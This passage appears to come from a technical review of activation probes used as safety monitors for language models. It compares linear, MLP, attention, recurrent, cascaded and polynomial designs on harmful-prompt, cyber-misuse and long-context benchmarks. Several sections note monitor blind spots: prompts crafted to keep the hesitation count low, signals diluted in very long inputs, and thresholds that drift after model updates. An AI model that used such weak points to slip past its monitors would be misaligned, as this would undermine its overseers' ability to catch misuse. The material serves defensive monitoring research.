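Length may also matter here, as it does for the signals of Vilas and colleagues. Chrabąszcz and colleagues removed the token count from the features, but a curve that crosses its mean once in N tokens has a crossing rate of 1/N, so N can be calculated from the rate. Their results for partial reasoning fit this explanation. The classifier scored 85.7% on mathematics with the first 5% of each solution, 84.2% with the whole solution and 77.7% with the first 50 tokens. A 5% cut preserves the differences in length between solutions, which a fixed cut mostly removes. Chrabąszcz and colleagues argue instead that the signal lies in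 the longer solutions, where 50 tokens are less than 5% of the text, and note that the static probe also gets worse under a fixed cut. In either case, a live monitor could not apply the 5% rule as tested, because a solution's length is unknown until the model has finished writing it.

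## Linear, MLP, attention and recurrent probes tested on the same trajectories

Probe designs are hard to compare when the probes differ in more than one respect. Boppana and colleagues, for example, compared an attention probe that reads every token with a linear probe that reads only one. Liu and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by training a linear probe, an MLP, an attention probe and an LSTM on the same denoising trajectories with the same labels. They used these probes as baselines for their own two-stage monitor.

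### Eight baselines on diffusion models

At each denoising pass, Liu and colleagues average one layer's hidden states over the positions in the text. For the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA models, this gives a trajectory of 32 vectors per prompt, from the fully masked response to the nearly finished one.

The experiments used four models: LLaDA-8B-Base, LLaDA-8B-Instruct and LLaDA-1.5, each with eight billion parameters, and LLaDA-2.0-mini, with 16 billion. The labels come from three datasets of prompts. WildGuardMix has 86,800 training prompts and 1,725 test prompts, and about 47% of them contain tricks for getting past safety filters. ToxicChat has about 5,080 training prompts and about 5,080 test prompts. OpenAI-Moderation, with 1,680 prompts, was used only to test transfer.

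The linear and MLP probes each come in three versions. One reads only the state from the last pass, one reads the mean state over all passes, and one classifies each pass separately and takes a majority vote. The attention probe and the LSTM read the full trajectory. Liu and colleagues credit the LSTM to Damirchi and colleagues, but they run it across passes instead of layers. Their version compresses each state to 512 numbers, then applies two LSTM layers with 128 units each.

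Liu and colleagues ran a separate hyperparameter search for each probe on a fifth of the training data. The grids had 30 combinations for the linear probe, 80 for the MLP and the attention probe, and 48 for the LSTM. They then retrained each probe's best configuration on all the training data with three random seeds. The table gives the macro-F1 for LLaDA-8B-Instruct, with the standard deviation over seeds.

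| Probe | Passes used | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | last | 86.6 ± 0.3 | 76.0 ± 0.4 |
| Linear | mean of all | 87.6 ± 0.4 | 77.2 ± 1.8 |
| MLP | last | 86.9 ± 0.5 | 86.9 ± 0.0 |
| MLP | mean of all | 87.8 ± 0.4 | 87.1 ± 0.2 |
| Attention | all, weighted | 87.8 ± 0.2 | 87.3 ± 0.9 |
| LSTM | all, in order | 87.9 ± 0.4 | 87.6 ± 0.2 |

### Separating the four effects

Comparing the probes in the table one change at a time separates the effects of using all passes, adding a nonlinearity, adding attention and using their order. The attention probe ends in an MLP, so the fair comparison is with the mean-pooled MLP. On ToxicChat, the attention probe beats the mean-pooled linear probe by 10.1 points but the mean-pooled MLP by only 0.2. The next table gives the difference in macro-F1 for each change in each of the four models.

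| Change | Dataset | 8B-Base | 8B-Instruct | 1.5 | 2.0-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last pass to mean (linear) | WildGuardMix | +1.6 | +1.0 | −0.5 | +3.3 |
| | ToxicChat | +1.7 | +1.2 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Linear to MLP (mean) | WildGuardMix | +1.8 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +1.0 |
| | ToxicChat | +8.0 | +9.9 | +11.7 | +3.1 |
| MLP (mean) to attention | WildGuardMix | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| | ToxicChat | +1.7 | +0.2 | −1.0 | −3.6 |
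| Attention to LSTM | WildGuardMix | −0.7 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| | ToxicChat | +0.3 | +0.3 | +1.0 | +1.3 |

Many of these differences are too small to be good evidence that one probe is better than another. With three seeds per probe, the standard error of a difference is √((s_1² + s_2²) / 3), where s_1 and s_2 are the two probes' standard deviations. For attention against the MLP on ToxicChat with LLaDA-8B-Instruct, this gives 0.5 points, more than twice the difference. This standard error also leaves out the uncertainty from which prompts happen to be in the test set. On WildGuardMix, 0.1 points of accuracy correspond to about two prompts.

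Using all passes instead of the last one helped the linear probe in seven of eight cases and the MLP in all eight, by 0.2 to 4.4 points. The exception is LLaDA-1.5 on WildGuardMix, where the linear probe scored 87.9 on the last pass and 87.4 on the mean of all passes. Both scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, so seed noise probably doesn't explain the difference. The last-pass probe came within 0.1 points of the attention probe, the best baseline for that model. On ToxicChat, the linear probe's gains were about as large as its spread over seeds for three of the four models.

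In 24 comparisons, including those on new datasets, the majority vote tied the mean twice and scored lower in the other 22, by up to 3.1 points. The largest gaps were for the MLP, which had been trained only on averaged states.

Attention made no clear difference on WildGuardMix. On ToxicChat it helped LLaDA-8B-Base by 1.7 points and hurt LLaDA-2.0-mini by 3.6 (80.3 against 83.9), both well beyond the seed noise. One possible reason for the loss is that ToxicChat has few toxic examples from which to learn the attention weights. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that when one label was rare, attention over the tokens of a response had a much lower AUROC than a mean-pooled linear probe. The paper attributes this to the probe getting little training signal about which tokens to attend to when the evidence is rare.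 But that experiment used each state's distances to 600 reference examples as features. In the paper's standard baseline, attention came close to the linear probe, so imbalance alone may not cause the problem.

The results show no sign that using the order of the passes helps. Averaged over the four models, the LSTM and the mean-pooled MLP differ by less than 0.1 points on each dataset. The LSTM scored slightly higher than attention on ToxicChat for every model, but it also has an extra compression layer and about 60% more parameters, so order may not be the reason. Retraining the LSTM on shuffled passes would have been a better test of this. The direction in which the LSTM reads the passes is also unclear, because Liu and colleagues number them backwards, and their formulas, taken literally, start with the final pass and end with the fully masked one.

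### The gap on ToxicChat may come from the threshold

The MLP's lead over the linear probe on ToxicChat is by far the largest effect. The MLP still leads by 10.9 points on the last pass of LLaDA-8B-Instruct, so its lead doesn't depend on using the whole trajectory. But macro-F1 depends on the decision threshold, and the two probes seem to trade off misses and false alarms very differently.

The mean-pooled linear probe is 90.9% accurate on ToxicChat, but a probe that always answered "safe" would be about 93% accurate. The recall, precision and false-alarm rates that Liu and colleagues give for a language-model monitor on the same data imply that about 7% of the test prompts are toxic.

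Once this share is known, a probe's accuracy and macro-F1 together determine roughly how many toxic prompts it caught and how many harmless ones it flagged:

| Probe (LLaDA-8B-Instruct, mean) | Toxic prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | about 94% | about 9% |
| MLP | about 74% | about 1.5% |

The linear probe catches more toxic prompts than the MLP but also raises about six times as many false alarms, so the two results could lie on the same ROC curve. If the logits of toxic and harmless prompts were normally distributed with equal variance, their means would be about 2.9 standard deviations apart for the linear probe and 2.8 for the MLP. The two probes are just as close on the other three models, with the linear probe slightly ahead on two of them.

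So the linear probe may separate the classes about as well as the MLP but flag prompts too readily. AUROC, or results at a threshold chosen on validation data, would show whether this is the case, but Liu and colleagues report neither for these baselines. The WildGuardMix results fit this explanation because the two probes make nearly the same trade-off there. The linear probe catches 83.5% of harmful prompts and flags 8.7% of harmless ones, while the MLP catches 83.1% and flags 8.0%. Their macro-F1 scores differ by 0.2 points.

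### Transfer to new datasets

For two of the models, Liu and colleagues also trained the probes on WildGuardMix and tested them on the other two datasets. The table gives the macro-F1 scores.

| Probe | ToxicChat, 8B-Base | ToxicChat, 8B-Instruct | OpenAI-Moderation, 8B-Base | OpenAI-Moderation, 8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last pass | 62.5 | 66.5 | 61.4 | 66.4 |
| Linear, mean | 66.5 | 67.8 | 59.9 | 63.9 |
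| MLP, last pass | 65.1 | 67.8 | 61.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP, mean | 65.4 | 71.1 | 62.1 | 62.7 |
| Attention | 67.7 | 72.2 | 65.4 | 67.1 |
| LSTM | 66.1 | 72.2 | 65.5 | 67.8 |

All the probes did much worse on datasets they weren't trained on. On LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the mean-pooled MLP scored 87.1 on ToxicChat when trained on it and 71.1 when trained on WildGuardMix. The datasets define unsafe prompts differently, so part of the drop may come from this difference.

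The attention probe has its best results here and beats the mean-pooled MLP in all four columns. On ToxicChat with LLaDA-8B-Instruct, its lead is 1.1 points, about the same as each probe's spread across seeds. On OpenAI-Moderation, the lead is 4.4 points, four times its standard error.

Much of that larger lead seems to come from the weakness of mean pooling. On OpenAI-Moderation with LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a linear probe on the last pass scored 66.4, well above both mean-pooled probes and only 0.7 points below attention. The attention probe may have learned to favour late passes, which generalise better to new data here. That can't be the whole explanation, because attention beat the last-pass linear probe by 4.0 points with LLaDA-8B-Base.

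The LSTM again did about as well as attention, with differences between −1.6 and +0.7 points and standard deviations of 2.0 to 3.0. The MLP did not consistently beat the linear probe. When both took the mean as input, the MLP scored 3.3 and 2.2 points higher in two columns and 1.1 and 1.2 points lower in the others.

### Why timing may matter little for these labels

The labels describe the prompt, not the response. LLaDA sees the whole prompt from the first step, so all the evidence for the label is available at every step. An attention probe gains most when the evidence appears at only a few steps, and an LSTM gains most when the order of the evidence matters. There is little reason to expect either here. If the labels described the response, a harmful passage might take shape at a particular step, and the results could be different.

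Every probe also receives hidden states that have already been averaged over positions. A harmful phrase of four tokens makes up at most about 3% of an average over 128 positions, and no weighting of the passes can increase that share.

Liu and colleagues tested no models above 16 billion parameters, so their results don't show what would happen with larger ones. On WildGuardMix, every baseline scored lowest on the largest model they tested, and they suggest its narrower hidden states may be the reason.

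### Agent runs with labels for each part

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) compares six probe designs on Beam, a language model with 501 billion parameters. The trajectories are tool-use conversations with a median length of about 19,000 tokens. A language model divided each conversation into chunks, such as a single request or action, and labelled each chunk harmful or harmless, so the probes had to detect both whether harm occurred and where.

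Each probe passes a token's state through a small nonlinear layer and gives a score after every token. The MLP scores each token on its own. Fixed-query attention takes a weighted average over all tokens so far, as do the probes of Kramár and colleagues. In global attention, the current token determines the weights on the earlier ones. The minGRU is a simplified recurrent network, and Mamba-2 is also recurrent. The last probe combines attention over the latest 2,048 tokens with a minGRU summary of all earlier tokens.

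The table gives the area under the ROC curve for false-alarm rates up to 10%, rescaled so that guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The standard errors are between 0.005 and 0.008.

| Probe | Harmful chunks | Whole conversations |
|---|---|---|
| minGRU | 0.884 | 0.950 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.878 | 0.947 |
| Local attention with minGRU | 0.875 | 0.949 |
| Global attention | 0.871 | 0.951 |
| MLP | 0.835 | 0.939 |
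| Fixed-query attention | 0.786 | 0.930 |

On whole conversations, the designs are nearly tied, much as in Liu and colleagues' tests on prompts. On single chunks, the recurrent probes clearly do best, and fixed-query attention does worse than an MLP with no memory. This is probably because a fixed query keeps giving weight to a harmful request long after the conversation has moved on, so the score stays high during a harmless reply. A recurrent probe can learn to clear its memory when the subject changes.

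Most of the gain over the MLP seems to come from access to earlier tokens rather than from their order. The global attention probe has no information about position beyond what the hidden states contain, so shuffling the earlier hidden states would not change its current score. It still improves on the MLP by 0.036, and the minGRU adds another 0.013. The two attention probes are harder to compare because the global version has eight heads and the fixed-query version has one.

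The labels used in training mattered more than the probe's design. When Alfano and colleagues trained a minGRU with one label per conversation instead of one per chunk, its score for locating harmful requests fell from 0.900 to 0.641, while its score for whole conversations rose slightly, from 0.947 to 0.958. The finer labels are therefore needed only if the probe must show where in a conversation the harm lies.

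The recurrent probe, a minGRU, performed about as well as the MLP when trained on 10,000 labelled chunks, and took the lead in locating harm only with larger training sets of up to a million chunks. It had no lead on 1,750 single prompts about cybersecurity, where it scored 0.867, the MLP 0.866 and fixed-query attention 0.873, with the differences within the margin of error.

Alfano and colleagues' main comparison has no purely linear probe, so it doesn't show whether the nonlinear layer was necessary. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, detecting planted instructions didn't require a nonlinear layer, since even the worst single-layer linear probe matched the best plain MLP (AUROC 0.948 against 0.947).

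### Reasoning steps

In *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026), replacing linear probes with attention probes raised the accuracy of detecting truthful reasoning from about 78% to 84%. The paper uses the probes to decide where to adjust the model's hidden states, but the attention probe brought no clear benefit for this purpose. Qwen3-1.7B solved 82.2% of GSM8K problems with the attention probe and 82.9% with the linear probe.

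Some questions about models that reason in hidden vectors instead of words seem to need a nonlinear probe. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) includes a membership task that requires relating a hidden state to a candidate answer. A linear probe stayed at chance, while the paper's more complex reader reached 76.2% and 74.2% in two settings. A linear probe that receives the state and the candidate side by side scores each separately and adds the two scores. It therefore ranks the candidates in the same order whatever the state is, and can't identify which one fits.

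MLP and attention probes scored 4 to 18 points lower than the paper's reader on this task and on predicting the final answer. Giving the MLP the full preceding sequence as well as the current state raised its accuracy on final answers only slightly, from 58.6% to 61.8% for GPT-2 and from 58.9% to 59.3% for a LLaMA model.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained a small transformer probe on the reasoning steps of Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters. After each step, the probe predicts whether the final answer will be correct. Its AUROC was 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracks, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's lead was real but smaller than 0.05, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for concluding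 that a probe uses information in the hidden states.

They also tried to locate the step at which a wrong solution can no longer be rescued. They had the model continue each solution several times from successive points, and marked the first step from which the success rate stayed at or below 10%. On the smaller model, a probe trained to find this step did no better in any of ten runs than a rule that predicts a late step from the solution's length alone. On the larger model, a probe trained to estimate the success rate did worse than the rule with all five seeds.

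In Alfano and colleagues' task, a harmful request can be recognised from the conversation up to that point. In this task, whether a solution is beyond rescue depends partly on later steps, so even a probe that used all the information in the states so far might not be able to identify the point of failure.

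## Using an expressive probe only on hard cases

A monitor can run a linear probe on every input and a more expressive probe only when the linear probe's output is uncertain. Such a cascade makes sense if most inputs are easy and the expressive probe does better on the rest. Kramár and colleagues pass uncertain cases to a language model, while Liu and colleagues pass them to a second, larger probe.

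In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) showed that a cascade should ideally escalate an input when the second classifier is more likely to be right than the first by a margin large enough to justify the extra computation. Nobody knows these probabilities in practice, so most cascades escalate whenever the first classifier has low confidence. This works well if the second classifier helps most on the inputs where the first has the lowest confidence. It can fail if the second classifier is good at only some kinds of input, if the labels are noisy, or if the data change. If a label is randomly wrong, for example, both classifiers are at chance, and escalating the input wastes computation.

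### Counting hesitant passes

Liu and colleagues start from the linear probe on the mean state of a denoising trajectory. They apply it to each pass separately to get that pass's margin, d_s. They call a pass hesitant if its margin is within a threshold τ of zero, and count the hesitant passes in each trajectory.

Training takes four steps:

1. Split the training set into folds. Train a linear probe on all folds but one, use it to compute the margins in the remaining fold, and repeat until every trajectory has margins.
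2. Set τ so that about half of the trajectories have at least one hesitant pass, and keep those.
3. Cut each of these trajectories down to the span from its first hesitant pass to its last. Train the second probe on these spans alone. It is either an MLP on the mean state of the span or an attention probe.
4. Train the linear probe for actual use on the full training set.

The folds matter because a probe usually fits its training examples better than new ones. Its margins on those examples would make hard cases look easy.

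At inference, the linear probe computes a margin at every pass. If at most λ passes are hesitant, its majority vote is the final prediction. Otherwise, the second probe processes the span, and its output replaces the vote.

Suppose a trajectory has six passes, with τ = 0.5 and λ = 2. A positive margin means "unsafe".

| Pass | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
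| Hesitant | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

Three passes are hesitant, so the monitor escalates the prompt. The span runs from pass 2 to pass 5, including pass 4, which is not hesitant. The MLP averages these four states and classifies the result. It can overturn the linear probe's five-to-one vote for "unsafe".

A second prompt with margins of −1.8, −1.5, −0.3, −1.2, −1.6 and −2.0 has only one hesitant pass, so the unanimous vote for "safe" stands. If this prompt were in the training set, the second probe would still learn from it, because a training prompt needs only one hesitant pass to be included.

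### How well the count finds hard cases

The linear probe's F1 falls steadily as the number of hesitant passes rises. When Liu and colleagues set τ so that 30% of trajectories had at least one hesitant pass, F1 was about 30 points lower in the group with the most hesitant passes than in the group with the fewest. It was 10 to 14 points lower for trajectories with any hesitant passes than for those with none.

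Some decline is expected, since any reasonably calibrated classifier makes more mistakes near its decision boundary, so the comparison with other signals is more informative. Liu and colleagues also counted the passes at which the language model itself was uncertain about its tokens, measured by the entropy of its predictions or the probability of its top choice. These counts separated easy from hard prompts less sharply than the probe's margin did. With half of the ToxicChat prompts counted as hesitant, the second MLP was 13.5 points more accurate than the linear probe on prompts selected by margin, but only about 7 points more accurate on those selected by entropy or top-choice probability.

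Uncertain passes also tend to be consecutive, so Liu and colleagues use a continuous span. On WildGuardMix, 64% to 88% of the escalated prompts were adversarial (written to evade safety filters), compared with 47% of the whole dataset.

The two-stage monitor beat the best single-probe baseline on every model and dataset, by 1.4 to 3.5 points of macro-F1 when the training and test data came from the same dataset. On ToxicChat with LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the version with an MLP scored 90.3, compared with 87.1 for an MLP on the mean state. The calculation used earlier for the baselines implies that the two-stage monitor caught about ten percentage points more of the toxic prompts at nearly the same false-alarm rate, so the gain does not seem to be just a different trade-off between misses and false alarms.

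### What the second probe should learn from

Unlike an ordinary MLP probe, the monitor's MLP learns only from hesitant spans and classifies only escalated prompts. Liu and colleagues tested each change separately on LLaDA-8B-Instruct. The table gives the macro-F1 of the whole monitor, averaged over three seeds.

| MLP's training data | Prompts the MLP classifies | ToxicChat | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
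| all trajectories | all | 87.08 | 87.82 |
| all trajectories | escalated only | 88.33 | 88.46 |
| hesitant spans | all | 87.68 | 89.28 |
| hesitant spans | escalated only | 90.33 | 89.54 |

On ToxicChat, escalation alone added 1.25 points and selected training data alone added 0.60, but together they added 3.25. The 0.60 gain is uncertain because that version's scores had a standard deviation of 0.93 across seeds. On WildGuardMix, selected training data alone added 1.46 points, compared with 1.72 for both changes together. Liu and colleagues therefore conclude that the relative importance of the two changes depends on the dataset.

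Comparing the second and fourth rows best isolates the effect of the training data, because both monitors escalate the same prompts. Training on hesitant spans improved the score by 2.00 points on ToxicChat and 1.08 on WildGuardMix, using only about half of the trajectories. In earlier comparisons, expressive probes needed more data than simple ones to show an advantage, but here a smaller set of hard examples was more useful than a larger set that included many easy ones.

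Selecting spans changes both which trajectories the MLP learns from and which of their passes it reads. Another test suggests that the choice of trajectories matters more to its performance. When the MLP read the mean of all 32 passes instead of the span, with the same prompts escalated, its ToxicChat score fell only from 90.51 to 90.13 in a single run. Replacing the span with a uniform average over all passes lowered the attention probe's score by 0.69 points.

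The first two rows also suggest that the linear probe is better than the MLP on clear cases. Both monitors use an MLP trained on all trajectories, but the second uses the linear vote on the clear cases and scores higher on both datasets.

### Computing cost and use during generation

Liu and colleagues calculated how many arithmetic operations each probe needs for one prompt. The table gives their figures for LLaDA-8B-Instruct, along with what a probe must store if it processes each pass as it arrives.

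| Probe | Million operations per prompt | Stored between passes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last pass | 0.008 | nothing |
| Linear, mean | 0.14 | a running sum |
| Linear, vote | 0.26 | a count |
| MLP, last pass | 2.10 | nothing |
| MLP, mean | 2.23 | a running sum of states |
| MLP, vote | 67.1 | a count |
| Attention | 35.7 | a running weighted average of states |
| LSTM | 163 | 512 numbers |
| Two-stage with MLP | 0.68 | a count and two sums of states |
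| Two-stage with attention | 5.10 | a count and two weighted averages |

The two-stage monitor with an MLP uses less compute than running an MLP on every mean state because it rarely runs its MLP. Computing the linear margins takes 2 × 32 × 4,096 operations, or about 0.26 million, for every prompt. Running the MLP on a span takes about 2.2 million, so the average of 0.68 million implies that the monitor escalates about a fifth of the prompts to the MLP.

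These savings hardly matter to a company that runs the language model on its own servers, because even the LSTM needs only a few millionths of the computation that the language model uses to generate the response. Liu and colleagues argue that efficiency matters more on users' devices. They report that the two-stage MLP uses an average of 0.26 million parameters per prompt on WildGuardMix, compared with 1.05 million for the ordinary MLP. This average understates the memory required, since the device must always store the whole second probe.

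Most of these probes can run during generation. A last-pass probe can run only after the final pass, but the others can update a sum, a count or a memory after each pass. The exception is an LSTM that reads the passes backwards.

Their timing comparison assumes that the attention probe runs after generation. It counts all 32 passes for attention and the LSTM but only the last pass for the linear vote. Measured this way, 1,725 prompts took 33.3 milliseconds with attention and 0.56 milliseconds with the two-stage MLP. The running update described by Kramár and colleagues would let the attention probe do most of its computation during generation, but would not reduce the number of operations.

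The two-stage monitor can also work pass by pass. The count never decreases, so escalation is certain once it exceeds λ, but the span may still grow until the last pass. To avoid storing every state, the monitor can start a running sum at the first hesitant pass and save a copy of it at each later hesitant pass. It can then use the latest copy to compute the mean that the MLP needs.

Scoring early may be less accurate, however. Liu and colleagues score finished trajectories, and the average of the first eight passes may be quite different from the average of all 32.

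### Thresholds and other weak points

When Liu and colleagues tested the monitor on new datasets, they chose τ and λ on a validation split of the target dataset. This required labelled examples from the new data, which a designer may not have. They say the choice makes little difference. In the transfer from WildGuardMix to ToxicChat with LLaDA-8B-Instruct, macro-F1 varied by 3.5 points across all the settings they tried for the MLP version and by 3.3 for the attention version. But these versions beat the best baseline by only 1.0 and 3.1 points, so a poor choice of thresholds could erase the lead.

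Thresholds can also become outdated when a developer updates the language model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) kept probes and thresholds fixed through such updates. The false-alarm rate changed by a factor of at least two in eight of nine cases for linear probes and in seven of nine for MLPs, while the MLPs' AUROC changed by less than 0.01. Resetting the threshold largely fixed this. A two-stage monitor may be more exposed, because a shift in the margins changes both the linear vote and which prompts are escalated.

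Nobody has explained why some trajectories stay near the decision boundary, and Liu and colleagues also leave open whether hesitation can be predicted before generation starts. Without an explanation, it is hard to know when the count of hesitant passes will stop being useful. The count may also add little to a simpler measure, the average margin. In one run on ToxicChat, the selected limit for the MLP version was 24, so the monitor escalated a prompt only if at least 25 of its 32 passes were hesitant. The average margin of such a prompt will often be close to zero. Liu and colleagues compare the count with entropy and top-choice probability, but not with this average.

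The monitor also can't correct the linear probe's confident mistakes, because the second probe never runs on those cases. Liu and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit this by writing harmful prompts that keep the count low.

### Polynomial probes

*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, combines the low-compute and high-compute stages in one probe. It starts with a linear probe on the average token state of a prompt and adds terms that multiply entries of that state together. The second-degree term covers pairs of entries, the third-degree term covers triples, and so on.

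Products can represent patterns that a weighted sum cannot. If two entries are each +1 when a condition holds and −1 when it doesn't, their product is negative only when exactly one of the conditions holds, which is the exclusive or. A squared term can separate trajectory B from A and E. Let m be a trajectory's mean minus 1. Then m is −1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for E, so 0.5 − m² is positive only for B.

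A probe with a separate weight for every product of entries would be far too large. With 5,376 entries per state, it would need 29 million weights for pairs and 155 billion for triples. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) needed 44 minutes to train a probe with all pairwise terms on states of only 512 entries, and could not train one on states of 768 entries within its computing budget. A linear probe did at least as well on the task it tested, which was telling singular from plural.

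Oldfield and colleagues avoid this growth by taking powers of weighted sums:

z = b + w · h̄ + Σ_k Σ_r c_k,r (u_k,r · h̄)^k

Here h̄ is the average state, k runs from 2 up to the chosen degree, and r runs from 1 to 64. Each vector u_k,r defines one weighted sum of the entries of h̄. Squaring that sum produces all the pairwise products of the entries, with weights determined by the vector's 5,376 numbers. Each extra degree adds about 344,000 parameters, and a fifth-degree probe has 1.38 million in total.

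The probe is trained one degree at a time. An ordinary linear probe is fitted first and frozen, then a second-degree term is fitted to improve its predictions and frozen in turn, and so on. The probe therefore still works when it is cut off after any degree. When all the terms were trained together instead, the shortened versions were unreliable.

A monitor can stop adding terms once the probability is far enough from 0.5, for example below 0.2 or above 0.8. A prompt with a linear logit of 3 has a probability of 0.95 and needs no further terms. A prompt with a logit of 0.4 has a probability of 0.60, so the monitor adds the second-degree term. If this term is −2, the logit becomes −1.6 and the probability 0.17, so the monitor stops and classifies the prompt as safe. Unlike Liu and colleagues' second probe, the later terms adjust the linear score instead of replacing it, and they are trained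 on the whole training set.

The table gives F1 on the WildGuardMix test set, averaged over five seeds. The scores cover only the harmful class, so they are not comparable with macro-F1. The MLP has about as many parameters as the polynomial probe.

| Probe | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 30B | gpt-oss 20B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.03 | 85.53 | 86.70 | 83.24 |
| Bilinear (pairwise products only) | 88.79 | 84.87 | 87.13 | 84.78 |
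| MLP | 88.49 | 85.48 | 87.86 | 83.77 |
| Polynomial, degree 5 | 88.86 | 85.57 | 88.05 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe beat the linear probe by 0.04 to 1.35 points and the MLP by 0.09 to 0.71. With about 1,700 test prompts, the smaller differences amount to only a few prompts. On Qwen3, the polynomial probe's lead over the linear probe was 1.85 points on validation data but almost disappeared on the test set. The gains were larger for some kinds of harm. On Gemma, accuracy rose by almost 10 points on prompts about private information and on prompts about stereotypes and discrimination.

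Stopping early kept most of the benefit. On Gemma, the cascade often matched the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters on average than the linear probe.

Oldfield and colleagues found that adding a degree sometimes lowered the probe's scores, and that scores levelled off when they continued training up to degree ten. With only one weighted sum per degree instead of 64, the probe often did no better than the linear probe.

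Oldfield and colleagues also present the probe as easier to interpret than an MLP, because one can calculate exactly how much each pair of entries adds to the logit. When a prompt asked for instructions to build a nuclear bomb, the second-degree probe gave a logit of 18.11, and the strongest pairs they highlight added 0.005 each. There are more than 14 million pairs, so an exact breakdown may still not help a reader much in understanding why the probe flagged the prompt.

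## How probes cope with longer and different inputs

Many of the comparisons so far tested probes on data similar to their training data. A deployed monitor must also handle prompts that are far longer, cover other topics or contain typos, and a probe design that performs best on familiar data can fail on these.

### How length changes the logit

Length alone can change a probe's output. The table shows the logits for trajectory C (0, 0, 4, 0) as steps with a state of 0 are added to the end. It compares a mean-pooled linear probe (w = 1, b = 0), the single-head attention probe from earlier (query and value of 1) and a maximum.

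| Pooling | 4 steps | 100 steps | 900,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0.04 | 0.000004 |
| Softmax attention | 3.79 | 1.42 | 0.0002 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Attention dilutes the burst less than the mean does because it gives the burst 54.6 times the weight of any other step. But 99 zeros together still outweigh the burst. To keep half of the weight among n steps, the burst's attention score must exceed the others by about ln n, which is 9.2 for 10,000 steps and 13.7 for 900,000. Training on short inputs does little to make a probe learn such a large gap.

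Taking the maximum score has the opposite problem, since every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold. The chance of a false alarm over n tokens is then 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n, which is 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 59% for 900,000. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so the real rate would grow more slowly with length.

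Length can matter even for single sentences. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) examines probes that compare two versions of a claim whose hidden states differ only at the last token. Averaging the hidden states over the L tokens of each version and subtracting gives the last-token difference divided by L. A boundary fitted to claims of one length is therefore badly placed for claims of another. On one dataset, a probe based on the difference between class means classified 66% of claims as true, and removing the division by L reduced this to 55%.

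### Million-token prompts to Gemini

Kramár and colleagues faced both problems when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on 1,928 short attacks of fewer than 10,000 tokens, 1,206 ordinary short prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. To make long test prompts, they combined users' coding requests with GitHub repositories, averaging more than 900,000 tokens per prompt. They built long attacks in a similar way, with the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

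For each design, they kept the best of 100 seeds, as noted earlier. Their weighted error averages the error rates e_i on nine test sets:

E = Σ w_i e_i / Σ w_i

The weight is 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security.

They compared three ways to keep a short signal from disappearing in a long prompt. The exponential moving average uses the weights of a mean-pooled linear probe, but takes the highest value of the running average from earlier, applied to the scores:

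y_s = 0.5 · (w · h_s + b) + 0.5 · y_(s−1), with y_0 = 0

z = max over s of y_s

Their "MultiMax" probe takes a separate hard maximum for each head. With x_s for the hidden state after a small MLP, its logit is

z = Σ_m max over s of (v_m · x_s)

The rolling attention probe computes attention within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result. It adapts the rolling means in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. For a single head,

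A_t = Σ exp(q · x_s) (v · x_s) / Σ exp(q · x_s), where both sums run from s = t − 9 to t

z = max over t of A_t

On the padded trajectory C, with w = 1, b = 0 and x_s = h_s, the moving average gives 2 and the hard maximum gives 4, however many zeros follow. Attention over a full ten-step window containing the burst gives 3.43, compared with 0.4 for a plain mean over the same window.

The table gives the results on long prompts and the weighted error over all nine test sets. Every probe except the one marked "long training" was trained only on short prompts.

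| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Hard maximum | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Hard maximum, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 38.14% |
| Rolling attention | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Design from automated search | 4.76% | 1.72% | 2.53% |
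| Attention, long training | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The results match the arithmetic. Mean pooling and ordinary attention miss almost all long attacks. The moving average and the hard maximum find them but also flag many ordinary prompts. Doubling the number of heads probably makes the hard maximum worse because the logit sums one maximum per head, and each maximum tends to rise with length. Rolling attention nearly avoids both errors.

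No design was best on every test set. The moving average missed only 5.4% of multi-turn attacks, the second-lowest rate of any classifier, but it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Rolling attention missed 26% of these attacks and flagged 11% of the harmless conversations.

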